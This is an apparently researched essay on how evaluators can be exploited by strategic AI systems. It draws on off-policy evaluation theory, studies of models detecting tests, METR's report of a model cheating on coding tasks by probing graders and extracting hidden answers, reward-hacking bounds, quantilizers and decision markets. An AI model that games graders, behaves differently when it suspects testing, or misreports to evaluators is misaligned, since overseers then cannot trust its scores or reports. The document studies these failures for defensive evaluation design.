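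In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, so the result does not show whether a model can detect that another model wrote the earlier turns. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 provide some evidence on this. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, 2.7 responses per 100,000 mentioned being evaluated, close to the 2.2 after its release. Both figures count only mentions in the model's written reasoning.

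The method can still miss a policy that waits for proof of deployment. Old conversations contain no references to later events, for instance, so a system that defects only when it sees such a reference would comply throughout the simulation. The method is also likely to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one.

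### Tests of situations that no log contains

Logged conversations provide little information about situations that have not yet arisen, such as an AI system having the opportunity to sabotage safety research inside an AI company, so evaluators have to invent these scenarios. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built them with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and simulates the results of tool calls for the model under test. To make the scenarios more realistic, they copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

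They separated two reasons a model might recognize a test. The environment can look artificial, or the task itself can be suspicious. To test the effect of the environment alone, they ran the simulation on ordinary coding tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code. When shown one real and one simulated transcript, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one, and the best model was right 62 per cent of the time. In the sabotage scenarios, the models could still tell the simulation from real use, and their explanations often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive.

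A model's suspicion that a task is a test does not distort the evaluation if the same task would make it equally suspicious in deployment, because it would then behave the same way in both settings. But tasks that arouse this suspicion may be very rare in real use, and a model that encounters one after deployment may have other evidence that it is real.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught. When reasoning before answering, a preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1 per cent of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

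Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make invented tests more convincing by using more computation. At each step, the simulator drafts several possible actions, a copy of the model under test criticizes them, and the simulator revises them. Another copy of that model then picks the version that looks most like real use. They then showed the model a complete test transcript next to a real one and recorded how often it judged the test to be more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the test half the time.

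| Model | Standard test | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped with every model, but all four still usually picked out the test. In coding tasks, running the model inside its usual deployment software raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 per cent and had much smaller effects on the other models. Combining the two techniques worked better than either alone.

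These figures look much worse than the UK institute's near-chance results for ordinary coding tasks, but most of the scenarios here were meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the task itself could reveal that they were tests. Making the tests more realistic also moved them away from their original purpose, especially for GPT-5.5. The method relies on honest reports from the tested model about what looks artificial, which a strategic system might not give.

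Average scores for concerning behaviour also changed in the revised tests, rising for three models and falling for GPT-5.5. The revisions changed the scenarios too, so these results don't establish that the models had behaved better before because they were being evaluated. Harmful requests became subtler and built up more gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 complied with them more often.

### When the scorer determines the estimate

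An evaluation can fail even if the system behaves the same way in testing and deployment and the evaluator observes it directly. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, encountered this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR itself ran the model on these tasks, so the evaluation was on-policy and needed no importance weights.

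The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks it hid code in its preliminary submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

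| Scoring of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it was not a neutral compromise. Self-normalized importance sampling has a similar problem when a policy avoids the records of the sickest patients, because the result describes only the cases that remain.

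METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of comparable models. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

An off-policy evaluator that takes its rewards from a scorer like this one has the same problem. Even with correct importance weights, it would accurately estimate only the score the policy would receive. It would also have to detect cheating in the log, including methods that the logging policy rarely used.

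The model's open cheating gave METR one reason for reassurance, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer such problems, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

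## Do cautious estimates and limits on divergence stop a strategic policy?

An evaluator can account for exploitation even if it can't reliably detect it. A cautious estimate subtracts a margin for error before the hospital compares the result with its approval threshold. A limit on divergence restricts how much the system's behaviour can differ from the clinicians'. Many cautious estimates are valid only if the policy was chosen without using the log. Some limits on divergence hold for every policy, but they restrict beneficial behaviour as well as harmful behaviour.

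### High-confidence lower bounds

A 95 per cent lower bound is a number, calculated from the log, that exceeds the policy's true value in at most 5 per cent of all possible logs. Thomas and colleagues developed such bounds for off-policy evaluation in 2015. Metelli and colleagues later derived one that requires only a finite average squared weight:

V(π) ≥ IS − R √( (1 − δ) / (δ · ESS) )

Here R is the largest absolute reward, δ is the permitted chance of error, and ESS is the effective sample size calculated from the true probabilities. With rewards of 0 or 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.36 / √ESS. The margin is 0.06 when ESS is 5,000 and 0.44 when ESS is 100.

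The margin makes the earlier gamble with a rare drug almost certain to fail. In that example, a policy with a true survival rate of 0.3 had a 39 per cent chance of reaching a threshold of 0.6. The policy has an ESS of 1.7 records, so its margin is 3.4. With that margin, it would need seven treated survivors in the log instead of one, and the chance of that is about one in a million. More generally, a policy whose true value is below the threshold has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing in one try, and at most 14 per cent in three. But good policies fail too. With an ESS of 100, a policy with a true survival rate of 0.95 has an average lower bound of 0.51, which is below the 0.6 threshold.

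The guarantee covers only a single policy chosen before anyone looks at the log. The earlier policy that repeated only the survivors' logged treatments has a true value of 0.50, but its estimate of 1.00 and ESS of 500 give it a lower bound of 0.81. The harmless policy that gives everyone fluids has the same margin between its estimate and its lower bound.

To cover 1,000 candidates at once, the hospital can divide δ by 1,000. The margin then becomes 32 times as wide, and returning it to its original width takes about 1,050 times as many records. The same correction took only about four times as many records when the errors were normally distributed. The bound used here needs more because it relies only on the variance, which puts only a weak limit on how often extreme errors occur. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows much more slowly with the number of candidates, but the inequality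 requires a known maximum weight.

### Variance penalties

Metelli and colleagues also turn the bound into a training objective. Their algorithm maximizes

IS − λ √( average squared weight / n )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It then runs the resulting policy, collects new data and repeats. The penalty discourages large weights, but the bound does not cover a policy found by searching for the highest penalized estimate on the same log. New data can correct the resulting optimism when the algorithm can run each policy in a simulator. The hospital would have to try each policy on patients.

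The penalty also depends on knowing the true probabilities. In the example of the dangerous dose with a reward of −100, the true ESS is 2, which gives a lower bound of about −308. The policy's true value is −49.5, so the bound is valid and the hospital rejects the policy. If the hospital calculates the ESS from a log in which nobody received the dose, it gets an ESS of 500 and a lower bound of −19, which is above the true value. A penalty based on the sample variance would be zero, and the policy would pass.

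The penalty does not apply to treatments that clinicians never gave. As the log grows, the margin shrinks toward zero, but the bias from the missing treatments stays the same.

### The worst plausible model or reward

Another cautious method calculates the policy's value under each model in a set of plausible outcome models and uses the lowest result. If the set contains the true model, this result cannot exceed the policy's true value. This holds for all policies at once, including one chosen with full knowledge of the set. If the hospital is 95 per cent confident that the set contains the true model, it can be equally confident that all the lower bounds hold simultaneously.

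A policy can still exploit errors that all the models share. For example, every model may add up the benefits of two drugs that are toxic in combination. A set of models that allows any survival rate for untried combinations avoids this mistake, but then the cautious estimate is the same for an untried combination that works as for one that kills everyone.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply worst-case optimization to rewards in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume that a developer has a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is r, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy, which corresponds to the logging policy. Under the definition they adopt, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

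To derive their bound, scale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals r times the proxy, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Nobody knows the remainder. In the worst case, it is lowest for the behaviour that the new policy has made more common, which gives

improvement in true reward ≥ r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

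Here m is the new policy's average proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average squared weight minus 1, where each weight is the ratio of how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there.

Suppose r = 0.6 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.25, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If χ² is 2, the bound is −0.2, so the new policy may be worse than the reference.

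The inequality holds for every policy within the reference policy's support, because it uses exact averages instead of estimates from a log. Outside the support, the true reward can be arbitrarily bad. In practice a neural network has to estimate the weights, and a policy can benefit from the network's errors.

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies to maximize this worst case in five tasks. They compared this max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. In the language-model task, a small model supplied the proxy reward and a much larger one supplied the "true" reward. The table gives true rewards in each task's own units and worst cases in standard deviations relative to the reference policy. The worst cases exclude behaviour outside the reference policy's support.

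| Task | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

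In the traffic, tomato and language-model tasks, the max-min policy kept 65 to 75 per cent of ORPO's improvement over the reference policy. It did slightly better than ORPO on the blood glucose task. In the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking, and the max-min policy did not. The comparison favours ORPO because its results come from the setting with the highest true reward, and a developer could not observe the true reward.

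The worst cases for the max-min policies are all negative, so the theorem did not guarantee an improvement in any task. Copying the reference policy would have given a worst case of exactly 0, since m and χ² would both be 0, so training did not find the best solution to the max-min problem.

The results also depend heavily on r, which the developer has to guess or estimate from a sample of true rewards. The researchers tried nine values of r in each of four tasks, and the trained policy earned a higher true reward than the reference policy in only 13 of the 36 cases. They report that low values of r make training too cautious and high values make it rely too much on the proxy.

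A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as vehicle speed and the distance between cars. This rules out implausible worst cases, and the true reward rose to −675 in traffic and −9.9 in the pandemic task. A policy could still exploit a feature that the developer left out. When the researchers evaluated the worst case with features missing from the proxy, the worst-case reward fell from 0.20 to −0.12 in traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic task.

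### The ratio bound

A simpler limit requires no estimate of the new policy's value. Let h(x, a) be the probability that action a causes serious harm to a patient of type x, and suppose that the policy never makes an action more than C times as likely as the clinicians did, so π(a | x) ≤ C · μ(a | x). Then the policy's rate of harm satisfies

H(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) h(x, a) ≤ C Σₓ p(x) Σₐ μ(a | x) h(x, a) = C · H(μ)

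The derivation doesn't depend on why the system chose the policy, so the bound covers every policy within the limit at once, even one chosen to cause as much harm as possible. The hospital only has to estimate the clinicians' rate of harm, which it can do by counting harms in the log, without importance weights.

Suppose a log of 10,000 independent records contains no case of the harm. If the clinicians' true rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper limit on their rate is therefore close to 3 in 10,000. With C = 100, the upper limit for any permitted policy is 100 times that, or about 3 per cent.

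The bound works best for rare harms. Clinicians gave the dangerous dose by mistake in one case in 1,000, so with C = 2 a policy can give it in at most one case in 500. That keeps the policy's value at 0.80 or higher, compared with −49.5 for the policy that gave the dose half the time. The bound becomes useless for common harms even at fairly small values of C. If one patient in five dies under the clinicians, C = 5 allows a policy under which every patient dies.

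The limit must apply to the system's behaviour after deployment, and the log must record the harm. If the ratio is checked only when the hospital queries the system, the system could still behave differently once deployed.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, enforces the ratio bound through how it chooses actions. It ranks a base policy's actions by estimated value and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy takes them. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely and the rest are never chosen, so C = 1/q. For example, the hospital's software could draw 100 recommendations from a model of its clinicians, let the AI system rank them, and pick one of the top ten at random. Any ranking keeps the ratio at or below 10, so the limit holds even if the system ranks differently after deployment.

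A limit on divergence works only if the base policy accurately models what clinicians do. If clinicians took a harmful action once in 10,000 cases and the model takes it once in 1,000, a policy allowed to take it 10 times as often as the model can take it 100 times as often as the clinicians did. If clinicians never took the action, the log provides no limit.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse a variant for an agent that observes false rewards in a few states. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most 0.1 per cent of states have false rewards, and at least 3.2 per cent have observed rewards above a threshold of 0.968. Even if all the states with false rewards are above the threshold, the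 agent picks one of them at most 3.2 per cent of the time, which is the ratio bound with a uniform base policy and C ≈ 32. Its average true reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94.

The usefulness of the ratio bound depends on what the agent samples. A single state with a false reward may be reachable in so many ways that most high-scoring policies pass through it. Sampling from the best policies would then mostly select different routes to the same error. The base policy would already exploit the error often, so multiplying that rate of exploitation by C would give no useful limit.

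### Long sequences

The ratios multiply across decisions, so a limit of c per decision allows a ratio of up to c^H over H decisions. The table assumes c = 1.1 and a log of 10,000 hospital stays without harm.

| Decisions per stay | Largest ratio for a whole stay | Limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.08% |
| 50 | 117 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 13,800 | None |

Keeping the overall ratio to at most 100 across 100 decisions would require a limit of 1.047 per decision. If clinicians chose a treatment half the time, the policy could then choose it with a probability of at most 0.52.

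A quantilizer could instead rank complete treatment plans drawn from the clinicians' past behaviour, so the limit C would apply once to the whole stay. But a plan fixed at admission cannot respond to what happens later. Ranking possible stays that include the patient's responses would require a simulator, and a policy could exploit its errors.

### Limits on KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the importance weight over the actions the target policy takes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses it to limit how far a score can drift from the reward it should measure. Let g be a policy's average score minus its average true reward, and let M be the width of the range of the scorer's errors. Then

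|g(π) − g(μ)| ≤ M √(KL / 2)

The average of a quantity under one policy differs from its average under the other by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of actions. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL / 2).

Like the ratio bound, the inequality holds for every policy. To compare the two, suppose the scorer completely misses a certain harm, so g equals the rate of that harm and M = 1. Each row of the table describes a policy that changes only how often it causes the harm.

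| Harm under the logging policy | Harm under the new policy | Ratio | KL divergence | Limit from the ratio | Limit from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.020 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.03% | 3% | 100 | 0.109 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.082 | 1% | 20% |

The two limits agree for a common harm, but the KL limit is far too loose for rare ones. As in the last row, a small KL divergence can allow a 10,000-fold increase in a rare action. KL's advantage is that it adds up over a sequence of decisions instead of multiplying. A divergence of 0.0002 at each of 100 decisions totals 0.02, which limits the change in g to 10 percentage points.

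A larger divergence does not always mean more exploitation. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of 0, where the scorer wrongly gives the second a score of 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 produces a KL divergence of 0.28 but lowers the average score from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 produces a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average score from 0.33 to 0.40.

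Wahi also points out that limiting edits to a system's prompt does not limit KL divergence, because one line of instructions can change behaviour substantially.

### Best-of-N selection with a safety filter

Developers often improve a language model's answers by drawing N responses, discarding any that a learned safety model rejects, and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the returned response is unsafe even though the safety model accepted it.

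Suppose that 1 per cent of the model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. The procedure returns such a response whenever its N samples include one, which happens 63 per cent of the time with N = 100 and 99 per cent with N = 500. With a large enough N, the procedure will probably return an unsafe response even if such responses are arbitrarily rare and both learned models have arbitrarily small average errors.

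The ratio bound describes this well. An unsafe response can win only if it is among the N draws, so selection makes it at most N times as likely. If 3 in 10,000 responses are unsafe in this way, the bound for N = 100 is 3 per cent and the actual rate is 2.96 per cent. For N = 10,000, the bound is useless because it exceeds 100 per cent, and the actual rate is 95 per cent.

Wachi and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't depend on N. Let κ be the share of unsafe responses among those that pass the filter, and let K be the average squared weight of the final policy relative to random sampling from the passing responses. Then

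|unsafe rate − κ| ≤ √( (K − 1) κ (1 − κ) )

This holds for any policy whose responses all pass the filter. With κ = 0.0003, limiting the average squared weight to K = 100 allows an unsafe rate of up to 17 per cent, while limiting every weight to 100 allows only 3 per cent. The first limit allows more because a few weights can still be much larger than 100.

To keep K small, their method, constrained pessimistic sampling (cPes), chooses at random among the passing responses, with weights that increase with the score:

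weight = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

Scores are clipped to a fixed range, and λ makes the average weight 1. A larger β brings the choice closer to random sampling. If scores range from 0 to 1, K is at most 1 + 1/β. The weight formula also bounds the ratio by the same value. For β = 0.1 and κ = 0.0003, the paper's upper bound on the unsafe rate is 5.5 per cent, while the ratio bound gives 0.33 per cent.

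The performance given up depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that κ = 0.0003 and that the scores of the passing responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Method | Largest ratio | Limit on the unsafe rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passing response | 1 | 0.03% | 0.50 |
| cPes, β = 1 | 1.5 | 0.045% | 0.58 |
| cPes, β = 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.85 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 10 | 0.3% | 0.95 |
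| Best of 100 | 100 | 3% | 0.99 |

In this example, a quantilizer's average score is 0.04 lower than that of best-of-100, and its limit on harm is a tenth as large. This trade-off is favourable because good responses are common.

None of these methods fixes the filter. If 3 per cent of the responses that pass are unsafe, sampling from them at random returns an unsafe one 3 per cent of the time. Wachi and colleagues warn that whether their method is safer than best-of-N depends on the reward model. If the reward model gives unsafe responses low scores, for instance, best-of-N almost never returns them, but a method that selects less strongly for high scores sometimes does.

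### Does caution rule out what a superhuman system is for?

A hospital might want a superhuman system because it could find treatments that no clinician would try. The ratio bound limits the benefit of such treatments just as it limits harm. If clinicians choose an excellent treatment once in a million cases, a policy with C = 100 can give it to at most one patient in 10,000, and if they never choose it, the policy can't either. Eligible-action rules have the same effect.

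The objection is correct and can't be met with a better estimator, because the log contains no evidence on whether a new treatment is excellent or lethal. Everitt and colleagues prove a related result for false rewards. For any environment, they construct a second one in which the agent observes the same rewards but the true rewards are reversed, so a policy's gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Therefore, without some assumption about which rewards are false, every policy's largest possible loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

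New behaviour can also come from combining ordinary steps. With a limit of 1.1 per decision, a system can make certain 100-step plans 13,800 times as likely, which may be enough to produce a strategy that no clinician has followed. Harmful plans can become more likely in the same way, which is why the bound fails for long sequences.

The hospital could instead widen the limit gradually. It would deploy a policy within the ratio bound, record the outcomes, and use that policy as the base for the next round. The table shows how long a treatment would take to go from one case in a million to routine use, if each round covers 10,000 patients and the hospital continues only while no serious harm occurs.

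| C | Rounds | Patients | Limit on expected harm in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 30,000 | 300 patients |
| 10 | 6 | 60,000 | 30 patients |
| 2 | 20 | 200,000 | 6 patients |

Each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, so a programme of 20 rounds would need a higher confidence level in each round. A strategic system could not suddenly make a rare harmful treatment common, because every round limits the increase to a factor of C. The guarantee does not cover situations that have not occurred in any round, where the system could behave in ways the records do not show.

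## Can the evaluator remove the incentive to exploit it?

Cautious estimates and ratio bounds limit what a policy can gain from exploiting its evaluator. A hospital could also try to set the rewards so that the policy doesn't benefit from exploitation. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem for experts whose forecasts influence a decision, and their main solution uses importance weights. The evaluation could also be kept secret or random, so that nobody can prepare for a particular test.

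### Lying about an action that nobody will take

The hospital's log has no evidence about treatments that clinicians never gave, but an AI system may have information about them from other sources. The hospital could ask the system to forecast the survival rate under each treatment, choose the treatment with the best forecast, and reward the system for accuracy. Robin Hanson proposed a scheme of this kind, called a decision market, in 1999. Experts take turns forecasting the result of each action, the decision maker picks an action, and only the forecasts for that action are scored.

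Rewarding accuracy is easy when the forecast doesn't affect which outcome people observe. A strictly proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives experts their highest expected payment only if they report what they believe. One example is the quadratic score. For a forecast p that an action will succeed, it pays

2p − p² − (1 − p)² after a success, and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² after a failure.

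An expert who believes the probability is q but reports p loses 2(p − q)² on average. In a market, each expert receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the previous one, so repeating the current forecast earns nothing.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this fails when a company uses the forecasts to choose between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance.

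If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind. The expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast hasn't changed and the company never scores the correction to the solar forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind cannot succeed, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment. The expert then earns 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9 on average for the solar correction, and the company never tests the false claim about wind.

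### Dividing the score by the probability of the action

The company can remove this incentive by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. Write φₐ for the probability that the company chooses action a, and sₐ for the expected score of the forecast about a. The expert's expected payment is then

Σₐ φₐ · (1/φₐ) · sₐ = Σₐ sₐ

The φₐ cancels just as μ does in the proof that importance sampling is unbiased. With two actions, 1/φₐ is twice the importance weight for a target policy that picks each action half the time. The expected payment no longer depends on what the company decides, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision.

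Suppose the company chooses the action with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other action 10 per cent. The table shows the expert's expected payment under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Honest forecast | Claim that wind cannot succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the better forecast | 0 | 0.22 |
| Choose it 90% of the time, ordinary score | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Choose it 90% of the time, score divided by probability | 0.22 | −0.10 |

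Random choice alone is not enough, because the company seldom tests the lie about wind. Dividing the penalty by the probability of choosing wind makes up for this, so the penalty for the lie counts ten times when the company does choose wind.

Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per student. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will concentrate on those. Students have reason to prepare equally for every question only if each has some chance of being graded and the assistant divides its mark by that chance.

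The paper also proves that a decision market cannot guarantee strict incentives for honesty unless every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company would never choose wind after certain final forecasts. Two experts who disagree only about wind then expect the same payment for any given report, so the same report is best for both, and it cannot be honest for both. A single expert whose own forecast determines the decision can sometimes have the right incentives without this condition, but an arbitrarily small change to the forecast still leads to a decision rule that gives every action some chance.

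Experts don't need to know the probabilities in advance. According to Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, it is enough that they trust the decision maker to give every action a positive probability.

The guarantee applies to one forecast at a time, and only if the expert cares about nothing but the expected payment. An expert who forecasts several times in the same market may still profit by misleading the other participants first and correcting them later.

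### The cost of testing every action

The company must sometimes choose an action it expects to be worse. It can do this rarely, but the payments then vary more. The table shows both effects for the honest expert in the example, whose average payment is always 0.22.

| Probability of choosing solar | Reduction in the chance of profit | Payment if the company chooses solar | Standard deviation of the payment |
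|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 points | +1.3 or −1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.7 points | +6.7 or −6.7 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.07 points | +67 or −67 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 points | +667 or −667 | 21 |

If the expert is an AI system and the payments are its training rewards, large payments cost no money, but they make the rewards noisier. At a probability of 1 per cent, averaging out the noise takes about 53 times as many forecasts as at 50 per cent.

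If the expert is human, the decision maker must be able to afford the payment. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no upper limit if the probability of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero. Because the payment is divided by the action's probability, a fixed budget sets a minimum probability for each action, equal to the largest undivided payment divided by the budget. For solar, the largest undivided payment is 2/3, so a company with a budget of 20 must choose solar with a probability of at least 1/30.

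Securities can shift the risk of large losses from the experts to the organizer. In Wang and Pfeiffer's design, experts buy securities that pay 1/φₐ if the decision maker chooses action a, which has probability φₐ, and the predicted outcome occurs. In their numerical example, an expert buys securities on two actions for a total of 2.05 and can lose no more than that. If the first action has a probability of 10 per cent, the organizer can lose about 18. With an ordinary scoring rule and the same forecasts, the organizer could lose at most 5.7, but the expert could lose 14.3.

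People may also not believe a promise to choose at random. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who has to hire one of two programmers. To keep that promise, the manager would sometimes have to hire the slower one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". The hospital's position is worse, because to reward a system for an honest warning that a treatment is lethal, it would have to give that treatment to some patients.

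If the hospital randomized over every treatment, it would also fill the gaps in its log. Importance sampling would then be unbiased for any policy fixed in advance, and the hospital could evaluate the policy without forecasts. Forecasts would still help with decisions the hospital must make before it has collected enough records.

### Paying for a recommendation

The hospital can avoid the random choice if it asks for one recommendation instead of a forecast for every action. Chen and colleagues propose asking a single expert to recommend an action and paying the expert a share of the result. In the energy example, if both investments would earn the same profit when they succeed, an expert who receives 1 per cent of any profit does best by recommending wind. The company can then always follow the recommendation.

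This works for a decision maker who wants the highest expected value, and for some other preferences. But it gives the expert no reason to describe the rejected actions accurately, and how to pay several experts who disagree is an open problem. A more basic difficulty is that the hospital would pay the AI system according to how many patients survive under its recommendations. It would therefore have to treat patients before anyone has checked the recommendations, which off-policy evaluation is supposed to make unnecessary.

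### Forecasting a proxy

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) have experts forecast something the decision maker will observe whatever it decides. Suppose a new treatment is equally likely to work or not. The hospital has a laboratory result that is positive with probability 2/3 if the treatment works and 1/3 if it doesn't. An expert has separate evidence of the same quality, which is also positive.

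The expert now believes there is a 2/3 probability that the treatment works, so the probability of a positive laboratory result is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The hospital scores the expert's forecast against the laboratory result, so 5/9 is the best report whether or not anyone receives the treatment. The hospital can infer the expert's belief of 2/3 from this forecast and combine it with its own positive result to get an 80 per cent probability that the treatment works. It can then choose the treatment that looks best. In simulations, agents trained this way made decisions roughly as good as those of a statistical model with access to everyone's information.

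A hospital with no evidence of its own could pay one expert a share of the benefit to reveal a signal, and use that signal as the proxy. It could also ask two experts and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty for giving the same answer regardless of the evidence. All three versions require that the signals be independent given the treatment's true quality, and that the participants don't collude. Copies of one AI system would probably fail the independence requirement, because they learned from the same data.

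The proxy also has to be right on average about the treatments being evaluated. Suppose the hospital used its outcome model as the proxy for the toxic combination of two drugs. Even under a strictly proper scoring rule, a system that knew the true survival rate was 10 per cent would score highest by forecasting the model's 90 per cent, because the rule would compare its forecast with the model's prediction instead of actual survival.

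### Experts who care about the decision

So far the experts have cared only about their payments. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers experts who also benefit from particular decisions. For example, a mayor choosing between holding a ceremony in a park and renting a banquet hall asks a weather forecaster how likely rain is, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it.

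Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40 per cent, the forecaster believes 30 per cent, and renting the hall is worth 0.1 to the forecaster. Under the quadratic score, reporting 40 per cent lowers the forecaster's expected score by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 gained by lying. Boutilier's compensation rule pays the forecaster for the benefit lost through an unwelcome decision. If the mayor adds 0.1 to the payment whenever the ceremony is in the park, the forecaster no longer has a stake in the decision and does best by telling the truth.

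The mayor has to know how much the hall is worth to the forecaster. If the true figure is 0.15, the compensation leaves an incentive of 0.05, and the forecaster can still gain by exaggerating by up to √(0.05 / 2), or about 16 percentage points. Boutilier derives general bounds on how far an expert will misreport and how much the decision maker can lose, given a bound on the uncertainty about the expert's interests.

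Nobody can confidently supply such limits for an AI system that may have aims of its own. A false forecast can lower the system's quadratic score by at most 2, so a system that values approval at more than 2 would forecast whatever gets it approved, unless the hospital compensated it correctly or raised the stakes. The compensation rule also assumes that the mayor will learn whether it rained under either decision, but a hospital that chooses one treatment doesn't learn what the other would have done.

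### Random tests

Instead of designing payments, an evaluator can use secrecy and randomization. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a developer who trains a model to score well on an evaluator's tests. The evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society, but has tests for only some of them. The developer may know about tasks that the evaluator doesn't.

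Suppose a developer can build one of two medical systems: a specialist that scores 0.9 on mild cases and 0.1 on severe ones, or a generalist that scores 0.7 on both. If mild and severe cases matter equally, the generalist is better, with an average of 0.7 against the specialist's 0.5. But if the evaluator publishes a test with only mild cases, the developer will build the specialist.

Truong and colleagues prove that no published, fixed set of tasks is safe from this if it omits part of the task universe. In some circumstances, the model with the best score on such a set is not the best model for society. Their proof adds an important task to those outside the test and supposes that a different model does far better on it. This is a worst-case result, and a published test could still work well if the omitted tasks required the same skills as the published ones.

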